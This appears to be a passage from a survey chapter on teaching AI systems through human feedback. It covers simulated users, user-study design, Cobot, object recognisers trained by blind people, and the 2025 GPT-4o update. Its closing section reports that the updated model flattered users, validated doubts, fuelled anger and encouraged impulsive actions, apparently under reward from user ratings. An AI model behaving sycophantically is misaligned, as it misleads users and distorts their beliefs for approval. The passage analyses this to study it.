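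Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results, so the simulation fitted some groups worse partly because the agent served them worse. A benchmark that reports only the simulated results would not show this.

Prompting the simulated user to be less polite shrank the average gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English of all ages but widened it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

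### Do simulated users make tasks easier?

The two studies seem to disagree. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode", but Seshadri and colleagues found that it made the hardest tasks look harder than they were. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user. However, its success rate fell from 60% in simulation to 39.0% with people on another set of tasks.

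In both studies, the agents did better on average with simulated users than with real people. Across the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded an average of 50.0% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with American participants. This gap is much smaller than the largest one in the other study, and it disappears for speakers of Standard American English, with whom the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time.

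The method of choosing tasks probably explains part of the result for the hardest ones. Seshadri and colleagues set each task's difficulty by running it five times with a simulated user. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). With more simulated runs, the agent might therefore have completed some of the tasks in the 0% group.

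Chance in those five runs is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The average success rate for all the shopping tasks was about 68%, so further runs would be more likely to raise the rate on these tasks than lower it. But each difficulty level contained only three tasks, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed level when the simulated user became less polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a steadier measure of difficulty, the average success rate across all their simulators.

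Most general-purpose simulators therefore seem to make agents look better on average, but they can make an individual task look easier or harder, so subtracting a fixed number of points from simulated results would not correct them.

Conversations with real and simulated users also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. With real users, they blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures and the agent for 24.5%. With simulated users, they blamed the user for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might concentrate on the agent's mistakes and overlook how easily people misunderstand it.

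### What carries over to teaching

Most of these users request something, correct mistakes during the conversation and leave. They aren't teaching, because the model's parameters stay the same and the next customer meets the same agent. CLIPR comes closer to teaching because it keeps the rules it has learned. But none of these comparisons shows whether feedback from simulated users would train a worse model than feedback from people.

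A language model simulating a teacher that volunteers every detail can hide a learner's inability to ask good questions. If the simulated teacher has a complete, fixed profile, the test can't show whether the learner copes with a person who is undecided.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that real people had helped to train. In 2023, 1,500 people rated replies from language models. The researchers used these ratings to train one model on everyone's preferences together and another that adapted to each person. Two years later, 530 of the original participants did a blind comparison of these two models, an untuned model, and one that received a description of the user in its prompt. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and their descriptions of their values and of how AI should behave.

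GPT-4o's overall scores for the models correlated with people's at 0.98 to 0.99, although there were only four models to compare. It was much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. It picked a person's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their real conversations and 32.3% when it held its own, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. If GPT-4o's choices had replaced people's ratings in training, the personalised model would probably have learned little about each person.

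### Screening first, then checking with people

Simulated users are most useful for finding large differences cheaply. GPT-4o correctly ranked both trained models above the other two, and the simulated kitchen user correctly ranked CIPHER last. Their rankings were less reliable when the differences were small. GPT-4o reversed the top two models when it judged people's conversations, and the kitchen user reversed CLIPR and GATE on familiar requests.

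Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. A result depends less on one model or prompt when several simulators agree, but the simulators may all behave unrealistically in the same ways.

Calibrating a simulator against people requires matching more than the success rate. If an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds on tasks 1 to 6 with people and on tasks 5 to 10 with a simulator, both success rates are 60%, but the results agree only on tasks 5 and 6. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore also checks which conversations fail and how, and reports that the ranking of simulators depends on the measure of fidelity.

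The measures used to evaluate simulated users also need testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Sets of measures adapted from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the ten. In tests with five of the faults, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index distinguished faulty groups of conversations from sound ones little better than chance.

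The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, though they had designed both the faults and the measures. On these measures, simulated users also looked more realistic as a group when they ended conversations too early, because the simulator without faults talked for longer than people do. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators against 351 real sessions, none was best on all three measures: ranking agents correctly, behaving like users as a group, and matching each individual user.

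Good calibration also depends on the human data. Researchers need one set of conversations for improving the simulator and another, with different people and tasks, for testing it. Both sets should include the groups who will use the system and, where possible, people pursuing their own goals. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* notes that earlier comparisons relied on role-players, who have no real purchase to abandon. For a simulated teacher, researchers would also need to compare its feedback with people's feedback on a learner that changes over time, because it could praise as often as people do but praise the wrong behaviour.

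## User studies: who takes part and what is measured

Testing a system with people avoids the assumptions built into a simulated teacher, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will work for its intended users. If eight engineering students spend half an hour teaching a robot a task that the researchers chose, their success is weak evidence that a retired cook could teach it her own recipes.

### How many people take part

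Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 people to test GUIDE. They observe that most earlier studies of real-time feedback had fewer than ten participants, and usually fewer than five. Those participants often included the system's designers, who can teach in the way the algorithm was built to handle, as COACH's TurtleBot trainer did.

Even if everyone succeeds, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all teachers would fail. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen teachers all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

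$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If no teacher in a study fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31% with eight teachers, or about 6% with 50.

Excluding a single person can change the result considerably. If one of eight teachers fails, the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of 47% on the failure rate. If the researchers leave that person out, the other seven have no failures and the limit appears to be 35%. *How Should We Teach Robots?* had only eight participants but avoided this mistake by counting as failures the roughly 4% of demonstrations that could have damaged the robot or its equipment if replayed.

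### Who they are

The calculation assumes that participants are a random sample of the intended users, which they rarely are. Many studies recruit whoever is nearby. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), researchers emailed staff and PhD students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The 27 participants had an average age of about 29 and varied in their experience working with robots, but even the novices worked or studied at a research institution.

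Groups recruited on campus often include people with technical experience. All 26 participants in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) were under 40, and ten had extensive experience of machine learning. Of the 16 people in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks $(ST)^2$* (2025), 14 had never taught a robot by demonstration, but six were familiar with robot arms.

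Crowdworkers are easier to recruit in large numbers than laboratory participants. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), 150 people from the recruitment site Prolific had up to 25 rounds to teach a virtual robot a number puzzle. A laboratory with one physical robot would need months to test that many people. But an online study has to run in a browser, and its participants won't go on to use the robot they taught.

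Studying a system's intended users can reveal needs that its designers didn't anticipate. *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft* (2017) observed 18 school-aged Minecraft players with an in-game character that appeared to learn from them. The researchers identified nine types of attempts to interact with the character and teach it, four using the game's controls and five using typed text. Players given only "good" and "bad" buttons could not have shown this variety.

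Readers often can't tell how closely a sample resembles the intended users. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction and found that participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It also found limited or unclear reporting of characteristics such as age, disability and expertise in the subject. A larger sample doesn't help if it leaves out the intended users. If a robot is for people with unsteady hands, recruiting 500 more people with steady hands will make the estimate more precise without showing how well the robot works for the people it is meant for.

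### Live teaching, order and practice

Researchers can ask people to judge recordings, as Cederborg and colleagues did with Pac-Man, or to teach a live learner. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, say that studies with recordings provide useful information about an algorithm but ignore what it is like to teach.

Researchers can compare two methods by having everyone try both or by giving each method to a different group. Suppose three people's agents score 40, 60 and 80 with method A, and 45, 65 and 85 with method B. Each person's agent scores 5 points higher with B, which is easy to see when the same people use both methods. With separate groups, differences of up to 40 points between people could easily hide that improvement.

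When everyone tries both methods, the first can affect how people use the second. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021), Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues had 24 people teach four agents each. For three of the four types of agent, people gave less advice when they taught that type in the second half of the experiment, which the researchers attribute to tiredness or loss of interest. Varying the order so that no type always came last spread the effect of tiredness across the types, but the results still come partly from tired teachers.

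Separate groups of participants are better when a method might permanently change how people teach. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* tested whether guidance from a robot makes people better teachers. Participants first chose ten demonstrations without guidance, and after the guided phase they taught a new task. Someone who had already learned from one kind of guidance could not test another as a beginner.

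The length of a study also affects its results. In a single short session, people may still be learning the controls, which makes a system look worse than it is. They may also put up with faults that would annoy them after a week. Only repeated sessions can show which effect is stronger.

### Correcting a robot that experts have already improved

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, tested a new way to correct a robot arm. In the usual method, HG-DAgger, a person who intervenes takes full control. BlenDAgger instead mixes the person's movement with the one the robot had planned:

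$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{robot}}$$

If the robot's share of control, $\alpha$, is 0.5, and the person pushes left at 40% of full speed while the robot was heading left at 80%, the arm moves left at 60%. This share falls when the person pushes hard, when the person and the robot disagree about the direction, or when the situation is unlike the robot's training data.

The researchers recruited 15 people and excluded one who reported the maximum experience with robots. The other 14 practised and then corrected the robot as it either put a can in a cupboard or scooped almonds into a bag. Everyone used both methods, first with the robot's original policy and then with an improved one, or the reverse. The researchers had made the improved policy in advance, using corrections from experts, so all participants had the same starting point and didn't have to wait while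 the robot trained.

It also means that nobody had to deal with the results of their own teaching. If a novice's corrections taught the robot to hesitate above the can, the novice would next have to correct a more hesitant robot, and the problem might grow. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The study shows how non-experts work with a robot that experts have already improved, but not whether non-experts could improve it themselves over several rounds.

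Participants finished successful attempts faster with BlenDAgger and spent less time intervening. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on speed were about 13 times as likely if the methods differed as if they did not. For workload the factor was 0.54, which is too close to 1 to show whether blending makes teaching less tiring. For perceived smoothness it was 0.26, meaning that the data were about four times as likely if people noticed no difference. The arm's movements were in fact smoother when control passed between person and robot, so a technical improvement doesn't necessarily improve the teacher's experience.

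The researchers also trained policies on the participants' corrections. BlenDAgger did better than HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons, but both methods gained less from non-experts than from experts. The experts were two of the paper's authors. On the real robot, they used a virtual-reality controller, while participants used a SpaceMouse, a desktop device for controlling movement in three dimensions. The gap could therefore come from differences in skill at the task, familiarity with the method, or equipment.

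### Teaching a goal that someone else chose

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers who correct a machine physically and explain the correction aloud. Suppose a driver steers away from a traffic cone, but the car also leaves its lane and gets closer to a puddle. The movement alone doesn't show what the driver wanted. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones!", a language model can identify which features matter, suggest how to change their importance, and rate its confidence. QuickLAP relies mostly on the words when that confidence is high and mostly on the movement when it is low.

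The QuickLAP study compared the full system with a version that used only the language model's suggestions, although the model still received information about the movement. The two were about equally accurate in simulation and similar in a pilot in which 12 experts taught a robot arm. But when 15 non-experts taught a simulated car, the full system had significantly lower error.

The simulated teacher had used phrases such as "avoid the obstacle", which correspond directly to a feature in the robot's reward. Non-experts often used phrases without such a direct match, such as "move to the right lane". One person told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. If the researchers had stopped after the pilot, they might have concluded that physical corrections added nothing. The experts and non-experts taught different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole change,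 but simulated driving had also shown little difference between the two versions.

Participants in both studies saw the behaviour they were supposed to teach before each round of teaching. Because the goal was fixed, the researchers could measure exactly how far the result was from it. But this tests only whether people can teach a goal they have been given. Outside the laboratory, people have different goals and may still have to decide what they want. One driver might accept a splash from a puddle to keep well away from a cone, another might prefer to slow down, and a third might not know which they prefer until the car has tried both.

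Participants ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives, but they had already been told what good driving looked like. Abi Nader and colleagues think it is realistic to assume a single correct behaviour for driving, where people follow the same rules. They note that people's goals vary more in other settings, such as assistive robotics and robot navigation among pedestrians.

### Performance, effort and frustration

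A single score can't show whether teaching went well, so the table lists four things researchers can measure, each with a reason not to rely on it alone.

| What to measure | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's performance | Success rate or reward in new situations | The learner may have succeeded by ignoring its teacher |
| The teacher's effort | Time, number of comments, workload questionnaire | A short session may mean that the teacher gave up |
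| Frustration and sense of control | Ratings after teaching, reasons for stopping | People may be polite, or enjoy the novelty |
| Whether the result is what the teacher wanted | A choice between trained agents without knowing which is which | People may not notice rare or hidden faults |

The effort teaching takes can differ from what designers expect. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* compared showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating in two tasks. People found evaluating the most mentally demanding and the least usable, and showing and categorising the easiest. This weakens Knox and Stone's case for praise and criticism, because judging a movement may take more thought than demonstrating it, even if it takes less skill.

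Questionnaires also need checking. Smith and colleagues used three questions to measure whether the robot helped people make corrections. If all three measured the same thing, people who agreed strongly with one should have tended to agree with the others. The answers were not very consistent, so the researchers advise caution about that result.

#### Being told "right" or told "bad"

Krening and Feigh compared policy shaping, in which people praise and criticise an agent, with a method in which people advise it what to do next. If a person says "right", the agent moves right for a set number of steps and then goes back to deciding for itself. It remembers the advice for the places it passed through, and newer advice replaces older.

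Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62, none of them experts in machine learning, taught both kinds of agent by voice. In the game, the agent had to find an injured person and take them to an exit while avoiding radiation. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the participants included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran.

People found the advice-taking agent less frustrating, more intelligent and quicker to respond. They also found it clearer how the agent used what they said, and thought it was better at doing the task as they intended. The agent earned more reward and took less time to train. Participants could stop training whenever they liked, and the better results and lower frustration suggest that they stopped sooner because they were satisfied, not because they gave up.

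The number of comments did not differ significantly between the two agents, so counting comments would not have revealed the difference in frustration. When participants explained their frustration, they mentioned feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, and having to wait for it to act on what they said. They did not mention training time or reward.

Feeling better may not be the only reason advice was better in the experiment. The advice-taking agent got more information from the same number of comments, because "right" picks out one of four moves while "bad" rules out only one. That agent also had to recognise only four words. For policy shaping, software had to classify freely worded comments as positive or negative, which probably made errors more likely.

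Krening and Feigh had first tested their method with an oracle and nearly drew the wrong conclusion. When the oracle gave advice at a random 20% of steps, agents that followed each instruction for five steps did worse than agents that followed it for one. The five-step agents kept walking into walls until the oracle happened to correct them. A person would have corrected them at once, and people who give little advice usually give it when it matters. With well-chosen advice, the five-step agent needed only "down" and "right" to finish the task on its first attempt.

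The oracle tests also show that the highest-scoring route may not be the one the teacher wants. The shortest route passed close to the radiation, took 10 steps and earned 102 points. An agent advised to keep away from the radiation took a 12-step route and earned 100.

#### Four ways to respond to advice

Srivastava and colleagues tested how an agent should respond to advice in a Minecraft maze that the teacher could only partly see. The agent could follow each instruction for one step, follow it for five, follow it only 60% of the time, or wait two seconds and then follow it for one step. All the teachers were new to machine learning. The first experiment had 24 teachers and a maze without hazards. The second had 30 teachers and a maze with water, and the attempt ended if the agent entered it.

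The agent that sometimes ignored advice took the most steps and got the worst ratings in both experiments. The one-step agent earned the most reward and generally trained fastest. In the maze with water, people found the delayed agent least frustrating, even though it took longer to train than the one-step agent. A designer who considered only reward and training time would have had no reason to add the delay.

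People's explanations don't fully match their ratings. In the experiment with water, 47% of participants mentioned how quickly the agent responded when explaining their frustration, yet the slowest agent frustrated them least. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a short pause gives teachers time to decide what to do next when they can't see the whole maze. In an earlier experiment, teachers who could see everything rated the delayed agent the worst. The comparison is less clear for the five-step agent, because it used a different learning algorithm from the other three.

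### A person in place of the learner

Researchers can also test a way of teaching before anyone has built the learner. In a *Wizard-of-Oz* experiment, a hidden person plays the machine. If that person is a researcher who already knows the task, they can't learn it from the teacher and may behave correctly even when the teaching was unclear.

Sheline and MacLellan (2018), in *Investigating Machine-Learning Interaction with Wizard-of-Oz Experiments*, proposed having a second participant who doesn't know the task take the machine's place. This person receives only the machine's inputs and can respond only in the ways the machine could. For example, one participant might press "good" or "bad" to teach a tidying rule, while the other sees the room and the button presses but isn't told the rule. If most pairs fail, the buttons probably convey too little, or people need help to use them well.

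Success in a Wizard-of-Oz study, where a person secretly plays the part of the machine, would be less informative than failure, because the person brings common sense that a program may lack. People also make different mistakes from machines. *Wizard of Errors* (2023) introduced a tool for adding machine-learning errors to these studies. When design students tried it, the researchers found several obstacles to reproducing such errors realistically.

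### From simulation to intended users

Krening and Feigh recommend designing a system to be pleasant to teach, testing it with simulated teachers, and then measuring people's experience of it. A longer version of this plan might suit a robot arm that uses spoken advice to learn how to put away an older person's shopping.

| Stage | Teachers | What it can rule out | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
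| Simulation | Programs with different delays, silences and error rates | A learner that fails even when feedback fits its assumptions | Whether people teach in any of these ways |
| Pilot | Eight older people | Common problems with the instructions or controls | Rare problems and small differences between methods |
| Main study | Fifty older people with their own shopping and kitchens to plan for | A failure rate above a limit set in advance | Whether teaching still works after the first day |
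| Return sessions | The same people over several weeks | Early success that fades, or mistakes that build up | How the robot does without researchers nearby |

If a setting fails in simulation, the team should find out why before abandoning it. An agent that walks into walls because its oracle gives advice at random may do well with a human teacher.

Eight people are enough for the pilot because its purpose is to find common problems. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight will have it. If it affects 5%, the chance is only 34%. The pilot also shouldn't be used to choose between two methods that perform similarly.

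Before teaching, participants in the main study would describe how they want their shopping put away. Each would then teach the new system and a simpler alternative, in random order, and choose between the two trained robots without knowing which was which. The researchers would also record effort, frustration and the reasons people stopped, and would count giving up as a failure.

Suppose the team wants to be confident that fewer than 10% of users will fail with the new system. With 50 people, it can allow one failure, which gives an upper limit of about 9%. Two failures would raise the limit to about 12%. If the system doesn't pass, the team should improve it and recruit new people, because the first group has learned to work around its faults. The team should also report every test, because a system that fails 10% of users has about a 3% chance of passing one test but about a 16% chance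 of passing at least one of five.

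## Feedback from people outside the laboratory

In an experiment, people give feedback because a researcher has recruited them and told them what to teach. People who use a system for their own purposes decide whether to comment, what they want from the system and when to stop. Few records of such feedback are public, and one of the most detailed comes from an online chat community in 2000.

### Cobot and its volunteers

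*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a software agent that acted without being asked and learned from people's reactions. Cobot ran in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual mansion where people talked and typed commands to act. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with 5 to 20 people.

Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people, or begin one of two kinds of "roll call". A roll call was a local word game in which someone announced, for example, that they were tired of a news story, and everyone who agreed joined in.

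Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Cobot also counted commands that people already used playfully, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. It attributed feedback mainly to its latest chosen action. This caused some errors because Cobot also answered questions, and a person who rewarded an answer unknowingly rewarded an unrelated action.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 pieces of feedback from 254 people, or about one for every 20 actions.

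| Pieces of feedback | People |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 218 |
| 21 to 49 | 21 |
| 50 or more | 15 |

One person, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594 pieces of feedback, nearly a fifth of the total. The 15 most active teachers, 6% of the 254, must have given at least 41% of all feedback. The teachers were a small part of the community, which had 4,836 active accounts, although many members may never have met Cobot.

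The researchers had expected a few people to do most of the teaching, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each person and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Suppose User M rewards roll calls 594 times and 20 other people each punish them ten times. If Cobot added up everyone's feedback, roll calls would have a total of +394, although 20 of the 21 people dislike them. With separate policies, User M's preferences affect Cobot only when User M is in the room.

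For most people, Cobot learned a policy close to random choice, because they had given too little feedback or had no strong preference. The policy it learned for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with 22% under random choice. The policy for User S, who gave 69 pieces of feedback, chose comments on the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice. When either of them arrived, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's tastes.

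Some preferences depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had just been several or when Cobot repeated an old one. User P followed Cobot to its "home", where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently wanting it to behave differently in private. A study that gave everyone the same goal could not have found these differences.

### When volunteers stop

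Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that an agent was getting worse. But people also gave less feedback overall, counting both rewards and punishments, so they had not simply switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have become bored, since novelty was highly valued in LambdaMOO, or they may have been satisfied and seen no need to keep commenting. Users M and S support the second explanation, because both gave less feedback even though Cobot had learned what they liked. However, they are only two people, the logs don't record why anyone stopped, and someone can get what they asked for and then tire of it.

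Laboratory sessions can easily miss this decline. The dog trainers, for example, had to respond to every step, so they could not gradually stop giving feedback as Cobot's teachers did.

Voluntary feedback can therefore mislead even when every comment is honest. Let $p$ be the share of users who are satisfied, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user will comment. The share of comments that are positive is

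$$\frac{p\,r_+}{p\,r_+ + (1-p)\,r_-}$$

Suppose a system has 10,000 users, of whom 90% are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied ones comment, the developers receive 180 positive comments and 300 negative ones, so 38% are positive. The system then improves until 93% are satisfied, but only 1% of satisfied users now comment. The developers receive 93 positive comments and 210 negative ones, so the positive share falls to 31% even though more users are satisfied.

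*Self-selection*, in which people decide whether to respond, can also skew feedback toward praise. In the comparison of human and simulated users described earlier, people seldom gave an assistant feedback, but when they did, it was usually praise. Developers can't correct for self-selection without estimating who stays silent and why.

Cobot's teachers were not typical of the public. Isbell and colleagues describe LambdaMOO's members as generally curious and good with technology, and they consider it almost impossible to repeat an experiment there. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but they show how unevenly people may teach when nobody has asked them to.

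### Teaching a phone to recognise objects

Blind people often know what kind of object they are holding but not which one. A phone that recognises "a can" is little help if they want to know whether the drink inside is apricot or mango. In *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers*, Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues (2017) explored whether blind people could solve this problem by training a recogniser on their own photos.

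For a week, eight blind people photographed objects at home, taking at least five pictures of each. The participants decided what was worth teaching, but this was not everyday use, because the researchers gave them photography instructions and asked them to imagine the finished app. The objects each person chose were often very similar. One person wanted to distinguish seasoned from unseasoned breadcrumbs, and another photographed only T-shirts. Some wanted labels to include washing instructions or where they had bought the item.

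The participants didn't always know the right label. They described objects as "another box of cereal" or "Pasta sauce, not sure what kind". Most teaching algorithms assume that the teacher knows the answer, but these people wanted a recogniser partly because they didn't know it. A laboratory task with known objects would have hidden this gap in their knowledge.

#### Photos that miss the object

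The researchers then brought the same people into a laboratory to photograph 15 grocery items. The participants took about 30 photos of each item, 20 of which they used to train the recogniser, and later took five more to test it. The recogniser started from a network that already recognised general images, so it had to learn only the new categories.

The recognisers identified 76% of the test photos correctly on average, but individual results ranged from 51% to 92%. Random guessing would score about 7%. A sighted person with no knowledge of machine learning reached 97%, and one of the researchers reached almost 100%.

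One of the two least successful participants held the phone too high and at a slight angle, so none of the photos labelled "diet coke" contained the can, and the recogniser could learn only what the background looked like. The other took some training photos from unusual angles, such as the top of a can or the side of a coffee pod, but never photographed those items from the same angles during the test.

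With only one training photo per item, recognisers did best when a sighted person had taken it, but with 20 photos, six of the eight blind participants got better results from their own than from a sighted helper's. Someone who always holds the phone at an odd angle will also do so when using the app, so photos that look poor to a sighted person can be good training examples.

Many participants used the 30 photos to cover unusual views. This resembles Cakmak and Thomaz's advice to vary positive examples, yet the researcher, who was the most successful person in the study, varied the photos as little as possible. That worked because the test used the same room and lighting. A recogniser trained this way might do much worse in a crowded kitchen.

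#### From a clear table to a cluttered room

*ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of clutter with 3,822 videos of 486 objects. Seventy-seven blind and low-vision people used their phones to record their own belongings, including keys, remote controls and Braille readers. The researchers asked for videos instead of photos because a moving camera was more likely to catch the object at some point. Contributors filmed each object both alone and among other items.

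Massiceti and colleagues tested four learning methods, each trained on a person's videos of isolated objects. The methods named the right object in 65% to 71% of frames in new videos of the same kind, but in only 50% to 54% of frames in cluttered scenes. The researchers describe the drop as 10 to 15 percentage points, but their detailed results show 15 to 19. Poor framing can't explain most of the drop, because the object was in view for about 95% of the cluttered footage.

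Accuracy also varied widely between people, falling as low as 25% for some with one method. Methods trained beforehand on standard image collections, instead of on other blind people's videos, did worse even with isolated objects, at 43% to 61%. These scores show that clean examples can give a misleading picture of performance in daily life, but not how well a current recogniser would work, because vision models have improved greatly since 2021.

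The benchmark probably leaves out some of the people who found recording hardest. Ninety-seven people contributed videos, but the researchers excluded 20 who did not meet the minimum requirements, for example because an object lacked one of the two kinds of video. An app for the public would have to work for people who record too little or stop halfway.

Teachers normally improve their examples by looking at them and replacing the bad ones. Kacorri and colleagues' participants said that one of their main difficulties was knowing whether a photo was good. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with MyCam, an app that describes the training photos to the person taking them. It can report problems in a single photo, such as blur, and describe the set as a whole. This would give the person with the missing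 can a chance to notice the problem before training.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

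OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

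OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but an invented example shows how a useful signal can do harm. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest reply until user ratings carry more than 37.5% of the weight, and then it favours flattery, even if nobody's opinion of either reply changes.

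#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was not independent of the training. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The teachers here were real users, but a test with a simulated teacher has the same weakness when the teacher and the learner use the same formula.

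Users' reactions may also have changed over time. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment that is pleasant at first can become worthless once the model has complimented everything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online posts in which some people reached this conclusion, while others valued the validation and said it had helped them.

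#### What remains inference

OpenAI did not say that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone made ChatGPT flatter users, and it has not published a test that removed only those ratings. The claim that users trained ChatGPT to flatter them is therefore stronger than the company's own explanation.

Journalists have also reported a commercial motive. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The newspaper reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but that managers overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In its own account, OpenAI also mentions worried testers and encouraging A/B results, but it says that users liked the model and does not say that their coming back decided the matter.

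Later research makes the role of user feedback more plausible. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

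This result also shows how combining feedback from many people can go wrong. Almost half of the participants chose one of the other assistants, and a company that gave everyone the most popular assistant would ignore their preferences. Collecting more votes would not solve this. Cobot could keep a separate policy for each of its 254 teachers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit them all.

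### Why companies' feedback is seldom public

In its two accounts, OpenAI explains its decisions but gives no feedback data. It does not say how many people rated replies, how often they did so, or how the ratings changed after the update. Outside researchers therefore can't check the explanation or repeat the analysis.

Privacy is one obstacle to publishing people's ratings of chatbot responses. A rating means little without the conversation it refers to, and people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified conversations with an automated system designed to protect privacy. Commercial value is probably another obstacle, since a competitor could use the ratings to improve its own model.

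Companies can still publish summaries of the feedback they collect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that people tended to rate a conversation favourably even when it had the potential to disempower them, for instance by distorting their beliefs. Training on such ratings could create bad incentives, according to the paper. But the ratings came only from people who chose to give them. To judge how well the ratings represent everyone else, outsiders would also need to know how many people had similar conversations and gave no rating.
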